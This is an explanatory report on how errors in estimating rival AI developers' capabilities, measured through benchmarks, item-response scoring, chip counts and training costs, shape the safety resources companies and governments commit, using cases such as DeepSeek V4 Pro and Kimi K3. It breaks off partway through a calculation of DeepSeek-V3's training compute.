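# How errors in estimating rival AI capabilities affect the allocation of safety resources

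## Rivals, leads and safety resources

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) decide how much time, money and staff to spend on safety partly by judging how close their competitors are. Governments make a similar judgement about other countries when they decide whether to regulate those companies. Both can easily be wrong, because developers publish only some of what they know about their systems and may keep the newest ones secret for months. Competitors are usually months rather than years apart, and many safety measures take about as long, so a modest error about a rival can determine whether a measure goes ahead.

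A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given time. Everyday usage is a little narrower. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* describes frontier models as the most advanced systems currently available, which leaves out internal models that a developer has built or uses itself but has not released. A rival is another developer or state whose progress a decision-maker takes into account. Rivals of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, include OpenAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. For the US government, the rival is usually China as a whole.

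A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another. Analysts usually measure it in months, by counting the time since the leader first had a model that scored as well as the rival's best model does now. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses this method and puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones.

Safety resources are the staff, computing power, testing time and security work that a developer uses to lower risk, along with the delays it accepts for that purpose. Anthropic recently committed several of these at once. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more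 than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety projects, including work on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). It had also repaired more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei calls the general policy of deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he distinguishes it from halting model training altogether.

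Some safety spending is harder to identify. Engineers who stop a chatbot from inventing facts both reduce a risk and improve the product, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes more generally that safety investment is hard to separate from product quality. Delay is easier to count than most other safety spending, which is one reason the debate so often focuses on it.

The safety-performance tradeoff is the choice between lowering the risk of a technology and developing it faster. For example, a developer might finish a model at the start of March, while a rival is working on something comparable. The developer's safety team asks for two more months to test whether the model can help people break into computer networks and to fix any problems the team finds. If the developer expects the rival to release in July, it can do the testing and still release two months ahead.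 If it expects the rival to release in April, the same delay would lose it first place and the customers and investment that may come with it, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

The developer may misjudge when the rival will release. If it expects the rival in April, it may release in March without the tests, only for the rival to release in July. It has then given up two months of testing to beat a rival that was four months away. If it instead expects the rival in July, it may test until May, only for the rival to release in April. The developer's model is safer because of the tests, but the developer has lost its lead and may well rush the next model to regain it.

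### Four things to get wrong about a rival

A rival's present level, meaning what its best released model can do today, is the easiest of the four to estimate because outsiders can test the model themselves. Their estimates still differ by months because they choose different tests.

A rival's speed is harder to estimate than its distance behind the leader. In July 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, third in the world. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). An observer who took the July ranking for a trend would have expected Moonshot to be near the top by autumn. Catching up depends far more on speed than on the size of the gap. A rival six months behind stays six months behind if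 it moves at the leader's pace, but draws level in a year if it moves 50% faster.

Outsiders mostly have to infer what a rival has not released. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months as a judgement call, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models internally for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The observation delay is the time between a rival's progress and when others can see it. If the two extra months are right, a Chinese analyst who follows only public releases sees American progress at least two months late.

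The last is how careful the rival is. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US Department of Commerce, examined this from the outside when it first evaluated DeepSeek's models and found shortcomings in their security as well as their performance. Such tests cover the finished product, so they provide little evidence of what precautions the company took during training or what it would do with a dangerous model. Yet beliefs about a rival's care may matter as much as beliefs about its capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), governments face a sharper choice between speed and safety if they perceive other countries as not adopting comparable measures. Losing to a reckless rival might be a disaster for everybody, rather than only a commercial or political defeat, so a developer that believes its rival is reckless can persuade itself that winning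 quickly is a safety measure.

### Random error and bias

Random error leads to both overestimates and underestimates of a rival's capabilities, in no pattern. A model may do a little better or worse than usual on a particular set of questions, and adding more questions brings the average closer to the truth. Bias pushes estimates in the same direction every time, so more data of the same sort only make the wrong answer seem more certain. CAISI (2026) reported a margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro's score, but the choice of tests made a much larger difference. The model was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests and about two months behind on the results DeepSeek had published.

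Some biases lead people to overestimate a rival. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, describes three habits of mind behind American beliefs that China is catching up. People mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the overall situation. Electricity is one of her examples of a resource mistaken for a capability. China generates about twice as much of it as the United States, and commentators infer an advantage in AI, but Qian says China is short of advanced chips and memory, and electricity can't be used to train models without chips.

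Secrecy, by contrast, leads observers to underestimate whoever is hiding something. When analysts date models by public release, the American lead looks shorter than it is, which can lead observers in Washington to overestimate how close China is and observers in Beijing to underestimate how advanced the United States is.

Bias is a worse problem than random error for safety decisions across an industry. Random errors differ between observers, so one developer may hurry needlessly while another is needlessly calm. But if all developers rely on the same test results, and those results overstate their rivals' capabilities, they will all hurry at the same time.

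### Who makes the estimates, and who acts on them

Developers constantly estimate one another's capabilities and sometimes publish the results. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic bases its view of China on computing power, where it says democracies hold a substantial lead. CAISI, a public evaluation institute, tests models itself. Intelligence and security agencies have sources that developers and evaluation institutes lack. On 8 September 2026, according to The Korea Times, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Independent analysts such as Epoch work from public data, and newsletters and officials pass their figures on.

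Many of the people who estimate rivals' capabilities also have an interest in what readers conclude. In its paper, Anthropic argues for keeping American computing power out of Chinese hands. A company that reports its own test scores has a product to sell. The figures may still be right, but these interests are a reason to expect bias rather than random error, and to ask who gains if readers believe the rival is close.

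Fewer people act on the estimates. Executives decide when to train, test and release a model and where to put their staff, while governments decide on regulation, export controls and agreements with other states. They do not always use the numbers as an analyst would. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reports that David Sacks, who led AI policy in Donald Trump's White House, told Fox News that the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead" in models. 80,000 Hours quotes him elsewhere as saying six to nine months, "So really, every month counts." The difference between three months and six would matter a great deal to a company planning a two-month test, but Sacks uses both estimates to argue for speed. Qian found something similar on a visit to Washington, where people told her that they would be more comfortable with pacing if the lead were larger. When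 she asked how large, nobody had a clear answer.

### Why the direction of the error does not settle the effect

The effect of misjudging a rival depends partly on who is ahead. Overestimating a rival makes the gap look smaller if the rival is behind and larger if it is ahead, and underestimating does the reverse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) analyses a mathematical model of states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States that learn they are close in capability cut safety drastically to win, while states that learn they are far apart compete less. The states in the model learn the truth, but a state that wrongly believes it is in a close race has much the same reasons to cut safety. Overestimating a rival could therefore lead a developer that is ahead to cut safety and one that is behind to compete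 less.

Developers may cut safety work when they think a rival is close. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes developers who respond to a competitor's announcement by rushing out a release and cutting planned evaluations short. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that government officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Competition does not affect all safety work equally, though. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expects fierce competition to increase spending on preventing many types of accident, but argues that frontier companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. Companies that believe a rival is close might therefore make more reliable products but prepare less for the worst case.

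A developer that believes itself hopelessly behind may leave the race, but it may also take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who lagged in a laboratory race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

When a rival seems far behind, a developer has more room to be careful, at least in principle. Amodei told ChinaTalk that without a lead over authoritarian countries "there's this racing dynamic". Anthropic used some of its lead over other companies this way when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and, in Amodei's words as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes them, likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But believing that a rival is far behind can also lead to complacency. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies,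 a Washington research institute, warned in the Fox report that China could catch up "if the United States falls off its game". He was talking about the race itself, but complacency could also harm safety work. A company sure that nobody can match its model may put off guarding it against theft, even though a thief doesn't need to be good at building models to steal one.

People who agree that the United States is ahead also disagree about whether it can give up some of its lead for safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump says the country is ahead and must not slow down, because it cannot risk losing that position. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power, converts it into a lead of one to two years, and concludes that the cost of safety measures is too small to matter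 to the race. Correcting either side's estimate of the lead by a few months would probably not change its position.

### The chain from estimate to safety

A claim that misjudging a rival's AI capabilities harmed or helped safety needs evidence for four things: a decision-maker held an estimate of those capabilities at the time, the estimate was wrong, a correct estimate would have led to a different decision, and safety changed as a result.

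Well-known episodes tend to supply only part of the evidence that misjudging a rival changed how safety resources were allocated. After DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, "everyone was saying" that China had caught up, according to 80,000 Hours, which thinks they were half right. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. The episode includes an estimate of a rival's capabilities, arguably an overestimate, and a very large reaction to it, but the reaction came from investors. It would be evidence about safety only if a developer or official cut a test or dropped a rule because of what they believed that week.

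Anthropic's decision to delay for six weeks is public, and so is Amodei's view of the company's rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" because he thinks the leading American companies are usually at most a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Nobody has shown that he misjudged those gaps, or that he would have chosen a longer delay had he thought them wider. Tech Trenches adds that no outsider saw the original start date, so the company's word is the only evidence that there was a delay.

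An error in estimating a company's lead changes its decision only if the error moves the estimate across the decision threshold. Suppose a company runs a two-month test when it believes its lead is longer than two months, and skips it otherwise. If it underestimates its lead by three months, it still runs the test when the true lead is twelve months, because it believes the lead is nine. It skips the test when the true lead is four months, because it believes the lead is one.

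Accounts of AI races most often take for granted the last step, from resources to safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an actor is safe as long as the level of capability it can handle safely stays above the level it has reached. A two-month delay does little unless researchers use it to raise the level that the actor can handle safely. A delay that makes one company's model safer may also give the lead to a less careful competitor, so that the company's own risk falls while the risk to everyone else rises.

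## Measuring the gap between released models

Anyone can test a released model and count its correct answers. Converting that count into a lead in months takes several more steps, and analysts who take those steps differently can produce estimates that differ by half a year. In the best documented case, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two estimates of the gap were eight months and two months.

### From test answers to months

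A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. For its May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It combined the results using an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treated the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. Averaging the percentage scores would have been misleading, because five extra points on a hard test may mean more than five on an easy one, and because not every model had taken every test.

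CAISI chose the simplest version, which has a single equation:

p = σ(θ − δ)

In this equation, θ is the ability of a model, δ is the difficulty of a task, and p is the probability that the model solves the task. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole table of results.

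The equation is easier to interpret in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When you divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. The stronger model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task.

Using one number to describe everything a model can do requires a strong assumption. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that a model that fails easy items but passes much harder ones has a surprising pattern of answers, even if its final score is ordinary. A developer that trains hard for some kinds of test and neglects others could easily produce such a model. CAISI defends the single number as simple and good at predicting results.

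CAISI also sorts the benchmarks into five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and gives each domain equal weight, divided equally among its benchmarks. Otherwise, a domain with thousands of short questions would far outweigh one with a few dozen long tasks.

Finally, CAISI plots ability against release date and matches V4 Pro to an American model of similar ability, OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI also fits a trend line through each country's frontier models, so that the result depends less on the exact timing of individual releases. Comparing the trend lines also gives a gap of roughly eight months.

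In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 calls this kind of figure a backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A developer deciding whether it can test for two more months without losing its lead needs the forward-looking gap, but only the backward-looking one can be read off a chart. The two are equal if the follower covers the same ground as fast as the leader did. If the follower takes 50% longer, a backward-looking gap of eight months corresponds to a forward-looking gap of twelve.

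### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran nine benchmarks on V4 Pro. Six of them show how much its gap to GPT-5.5, the strongest OpenAI model in the comparison, depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 100% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | Public | 81% | 74% |
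| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | Public | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 78% | 44% |

V4 Pro is six points behind on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, but 34 points behind on PortBench, a held-out benchmark that CAISI built. A reader who saw only the science result would think the two models were close in capability.

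After fitting its equation to all the results, CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1260, each with a margin of error of 28. CAISI says that 200 points on this scale triple the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times V4 Pro's odds (3 to the power of 2.3). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) uses the same kind of scale but equates 400 points with a tenfold increase in odds, which makes the ratio about 14. The two ratios differ only because of rounding. With either one, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

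The factor of 12 applies to the odds of solving a single task, and it is only as accurate as the equation. It can't be recovered from the percentages in the table. On PortBench, the odds are about 3.5 for GPT-5.5 and 0.8 for V4 Pro, a ratio of roughly 4.5. Most benchmarks mix tasks that both models nearly always solve with tasks that neither can, which brings their average scores closer together.

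The margin of error is small when converted into time. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4 Pro, so if V4 Pro was about equal to GPT-5, the American frontier had gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 57 a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points equals about two weeks, while changing the tests shifts the estimated gap by six months.

CAISI inferred the two-month estimate from the scores in DeepSeek's technical report. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. CAISI reran one of those benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result as DeepSeek. There is little sign that DeepSeek misreported its scores, so the disagreement is mostly about which tests should count.

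If CAISI's weights are applied to the nine tests in the evaluation, the three on which V4 Pro did worst make up half of the total. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth, because each is the only test in its domain, and PortBench counts for a tenth. Three mathematics tests on which V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% together count for a fifth.

Hard tests also have more influence than their nominal weights suggest. In this equation, the information one answer gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. A task with a 96% chance contributes about 0.04, and one with a 44% chance contributes about 0.25, six times as much. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about language models, objects that PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 have a huge effect on CAISI's overall score and can exaggerate the difference between models. They do have a strong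 influence, but partly because they can still tell the best models apart.

### Percentages and months in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, published estimates of the gap varied widely. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, cites a 5 October report by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. Lea put the best Chinese models 3% behind their American rivals, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure comes from LiveBench, a public ranking, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

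In Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with earlier closed models and estimated that it was six to seven months behind. The estimate covers only cybersecurity. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Users can reach closed models only through the developer's own service or its partners. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* repeated the number but described it as a gap "in intelligence".

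The same article is the source of the claim that Chinese models may be up to nine months behind. That figure is a projection from the three to six months that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated for open-weight models in September. It assumes that tighter controls on rented chips and on distillation will slow Chinese developers down. The article gives no test or calculation to support it.

| Source | Model | Basis | Gap |
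|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times, October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | LiveBench | 81.1 against 83.4, or 3% |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 47 against 65, or 28% |
| Tom's Hardware, November | Chinese models generally | Projection | Up to 9 months |

The two percentages in the table seem to contradict each other, and so do their trends. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63. By November, that three-point gap had grown to 18, while the gap on LiveBench had shrunk to its lowest on record. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse, and American companies had released stronger models. The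 published totals don't show how much each change widened the gap on the index.

The gap in test scores can also shrink while the lag in months grows. Suppose the leader scores 50% on a test in January, 80% in July, 90% the following January and 92% the July after that. In the first July the follower scores 50%, so it is 30 points and six months behind. A year later it scores 80%, so it is 12 points and twelve months behind. The leader's progress on this test has slowed because it has little left to gain. Anyone who took the smaller score gap as a sign that the follower was catching up would have overestimated the follower.

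When the frontier moves fast, a large percentage gap can instead correspond to a short gap in time. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported in June that Anthropic's Fable 5 was about 17% better than GLM-5.2 on an average of benchmark tasks. A Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out in February, so the gap in time was only about four months.

Even with one set of scores, an analyst has to choose how to convert them into a time lag. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, on its Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks into one scale. But Epoch estimates that the frontier advances 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points take nearly seven months. Much of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch repeatedly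 redraws the scores within their margins of error and counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the draws. Epoch's write-up, *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, gives an average lag of six months if the open model's best estimate must be higher. A company planning a five-month delay could therefore conclude from the same test results either that the delay is too long or that it is acceptable.

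### Which way the errors run

Most of the known biases in public comparisons make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. One such bias is that developers publish the benchmark results that flatter them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers can also target benchmarks when they choose training data. Interconnects AI's *GLM-5.3* reports that many companies buy data aimed at the benchmarks on which they trail, and that benchmark rankings directly affect Z.ai's share price. American developers tune for benchmarks too, but Interconnects AI presumes that Chinese developers do so slightly more, because they want to appear close behind the leaders. It adds that the models are strong in their own right.

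Saturated tests, on which the best models already score close to the maximum, have a similar effect. In late 2025, CAISI (2025) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. It scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and was slightly ahead on one mathematics test. But on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks that require many steps, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%. A newspaper that averaged the knowledge and mathematics scores could have reported that China had drawn level, even though scores on those tests were too close to the maximum to reveal much of a gap.

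Training on the test questions is harder to detect. Public questions can end up in training data by accident, and a model that has seen the answers will score above its real ability. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment looked for this effect in *How far behind are open models* by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. For the newer GLM-5.2, Hindustan Times puts the gap at about seven months on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems, and a year on SimpleBench, which uses trick questions to test common sense.

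Training on the public questions could explain these gaps, but so could poor generalisation. Private tests often require different skills, and a model may do badly on unfamiliar tasks even if it never trained on the public answers. CAISI's results for V4 Pro are mixed. In software engineering, the gap to GPT-5.5 is seven points on the public test and 34 on the private one, as one would expect from contamination. But the gap is 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is also public. New tests don't always expose a weakness, either. GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on an exam of office work that Artificial Analysis released on 19 June, after GLM-5.2 had come out.

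Limits on computing effort tend to have the opposite effect. Models write out their reasoning in tokens (fragments of text), and an evaluator usually stops a long task after a set number. CAISI allowed the equivalent of one million tokens per task on PortBench and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. It counted output tokens in full, new input tokens at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeated text, at a further 2%. A model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer may run out first, and Chinese models often need more. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* page, the model used 170 million output tokens to complete the company's index, against a median of 72 million for comparable models. Hindustan Times cites research by Du Zheng of Georgia Tech and others in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to get essentially the same result.

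A tight token budget can therefore lead observers to underestimate a rival that is willing to pay for more tokens. It is less clear how much this distorts the gap, since American models also gain from larger budgets. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. With two million tokens, the model succeeded half the time on cybersecurity tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours. With ten million, the task length at which it succeeded half the time rose to 10.5 hours.

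The software around a model matters for the same reason. Interconnects AI criticizes CAISI and Epoch for testing coding with a plain, standard set of tools, when developers train their models to work inside richer ones such as Claude Code. Prompt wording can matter too. CAISI used Z.ai's own instructions when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and found scores 5–10% lower without them. That difference would have been enough to reverse the ranking on tests where the best models are two or three points apart.

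Counting refusals as failures underrates the model with stronger safeguards. If an American model declines a cybersecurity question that a Chinese model attempts, the Chinese model looks closer in capability than it is. CAISI therefore asked for versions of the American models without the separate filters that normally surround them, but it left the trained tendency to refuse in both the American and Chinese models. Most outside researchers can't get the filters removed, so their cybersecurity comparisons are more likely to underrate American models. CAISI's figures, however, overstate what an ordinary customer can do with those models, so a regulator interested in misuse would want results both with and without the filters.

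A distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, can earn high benchmark scores that reflect a real ability to produce good answers. But the copied answers cover some tasks better than others, so its benchmark average may exceed its ability on tasks the original model was never given. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi, who believes that GLM-5.2 was distilled from Claude, treats its benchmark scores as a ceiling on its quality. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

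Distillation probably distorts estimates of how fast a rival is improving more than estimates of its current capabilities. Training on the leader's outputs can quickly close much of a gap, but it helps less with overtaking the leader, and it depends on access that the leader can restrict. Extending the rival's past trend would therefore overestimate its future capabilities. The nine-month projection in Tom's Hardware relies on this reasoning, though nobody has shown how much of Chinese developers' pace would remain if distillation stopped.

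### Can outsiders trust a government's private tests?

Keeping a test's questions secret protects it from contamination but also keeps critics from examining it. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening while the Artificial Analysis index at the time showed a fairly steady gap. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also restricts the sale of advanced chips to Chinese customers, and a wide gap would suggest that the restrictions work. But the department may not always want a wide gap, since officials who want money or urgency have reason to prefer a narrow one.

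CAISI says in its evaluation of V4 Pro that it committed to the benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on results. That would prevent it from running many tests and keeping only the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, but it does not show that the set was fair or that a fifth is the right weight for abstract puzzles. Outsiders also can't judge whether PortBench resembles the work that matters to them until CAISI publishes the fuller description it has promised.

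The set of benchmarks also changes between evaluations. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, compared with eight for V4 Pro. Some of this two-month difference may come from the change of tests rather than from Chinese progress. The 15 benchmarks behind the July chart include no test of abstract reasoning, while in May CAISI had used ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests. The July set also added ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

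The best support for CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap comes from outside the American government. Ihle used private benchmarks, with a different method and mostly different tests from CAISI's, and found a gap of eight to ten months for open models. Interconnects AI used Epoch's index, which is based largely on public benchmarks, and puts the gap between open and closed models at roughly three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. If public benchmarks overstate the abilities of the trailing models, an estimate based on them should be lower, so the two results conflict less than they appear to, though they don't settle whether the gap is widening.

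### Kimi K3 and joint testing

Kimi K3 shows that a single overall figure can hide large differences in specific capabilities. In July 2026, when K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested it and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It reached the test's highest level on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. In a simulated 32-step network exercise, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the exercise in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven.

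The institutes did not report K3's lag in months or give it an overall score. Their estimate of its general cybersecurity ability has an unusually wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench. Still, K3 was far behind the leading models in cybersecurity, even though it was close behind them on a general index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation, but the test was not designed to find the cause.

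The gap in one domain can also be smaller than the overall gap. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 from December overall, but in cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6 from February. Which figure a developer should use depends on what it is trying to make safe. If it is delaying a model's release to prevent attacks on computer networks, it needs to know how soon a rival will release one that is equally good at such attacks. A general ranking could lead it to end the delay too early or too late.

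Testing by two institutes can correct errors specific to one of them, such as a faulty setup or a benchmark that happens to suit certain models. UK AISI compared open and closed models on 70 cybersecurity tasks, as The Decoder reported in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. It also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. Because the two institutes used different tests, their agreement on the same American model is better evidence than either result alone. UK AISI found a lag of about seven months on simulated networks, but it considered that result weaker because it was based on fewer scenarios. It also warned that it had not tuned its tests for open models and might slightly underestimate them.

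Involving a second institute also reveals small inconsistencies. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report and 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about K3, but it is larger than the standard error of 0.9 points CAISI had reported. If the two institutes published the settings for both runs, outsiders could see how much of a score is due to the model rather than the settings.

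Joint testing is less useful against errors that the partners share. ExploitBench is public, so Moonshot could have trained on it, and the way K3 was hosted limited both institutes to a selection of tests. Britain and the United States are allies, so a Chinese official who distrusts CAISI has little reason to trust a report it wrote with the British institute. Both institutes tested a model that Moonshot had chosen to release, which provides little evidence about any stronger internal model on either side.

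## Estimating chips, costs and unreleased models

When outsiders have no model to test, they use a rival's chips, electricity, money and staff to estimate what it could have built. An American official usually has to assess DeepSeek's next model this way, as does a Chinese developer assessing Anthropic's. These resources limit what a company can train, but two companies with the same chips can produce very different models, and companies have reasons to hide how many chips they own.

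### What outsiders can see

Chips are the most closely watched input. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, publishes its data-centre revenue every quarter but doesn't consistently divide it by type of chip. Epoch AI estimates the mix from the company's earnings commentary, then uses prices to convert revenue into a number of chips. If an estimate assumes an average price of $40,000 and the actual average is $30,000, Nvidia sold a third more chips than estimated.

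Chips also differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would have the same peak speed. The measure ignores memory, software and the connections between chips, which affect how much work the chips do in practice.

| Evidence | What analysts observe | What they assume | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
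| Chip production | Revenue, factory capacity, memory supply, dismantled chips | Prices, product mix, share of chips that work | Too high if a needed part is scarce, too low if there are hidden stockpiles |
| Imports | Customs records | Honest labels and destinations | Too low |
| Smuggling | Indictments, press investigations, black-market sellers | How much smuggling comes to light | Either |
| Satellite images and power data | Buildings, cooling equipment, grid connections | Chips per megawatt, how full the buildings are | Too high for half-empty sites, too low for rented chips |
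| Published training costs | Chip-hours and an hourly price | That the figure covers everything | Too low for total spending |
| Hiring | Job adverts and recruitment pitches | That recruiters describe the company accurately | Too high |
| Intelligence reporting | Informants, intercepted messages | That the sources know and tell the truth | Either |

Power data can be used to estimate the maximum number of chips at a single site. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so a 100-megawatt data centre could run about 70,000 of them. The actual number used for AI could be lower, because the site may be half empty or do other work. Estimates of a company's total computing power can instead be too low, because companies rent chips in places that nobody connects with them. According to Tom's Hardware, data centres in other Asian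 countries have long rented computing capacity to Chinese customers.

Evidence from hiring is weaker. DeepSeek offered recruits at Chinese universities "unlimited access to 10,000 GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips most developers use for training), according to the news site Vietnam Insiders. A recruiter has an incentive to make the number sound large, and the offer doesn't show which chips they were or whether DeepSeek could use them all for one model.

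ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing power. But outsiders can't check intelligence agencies' estimates, and these can be wrong. An informant can be mistaken or boastful, and an agency that fears missing a threat may prefer the higher of two estimates.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with an unusually detailed account of its training. The company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same computing power but slower connections, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each trillion tokens of training text took the cluster 3.7 days, so the full 14.8 trillion took about 55 days, or 2.66 million chip-hours. Later, much smaller training stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek multiplied this by a rental price of $2 an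 hour and got $5.576 million.

The number of chip-hours is plausible. Epoch AI checked it with a standard rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the calculation is:

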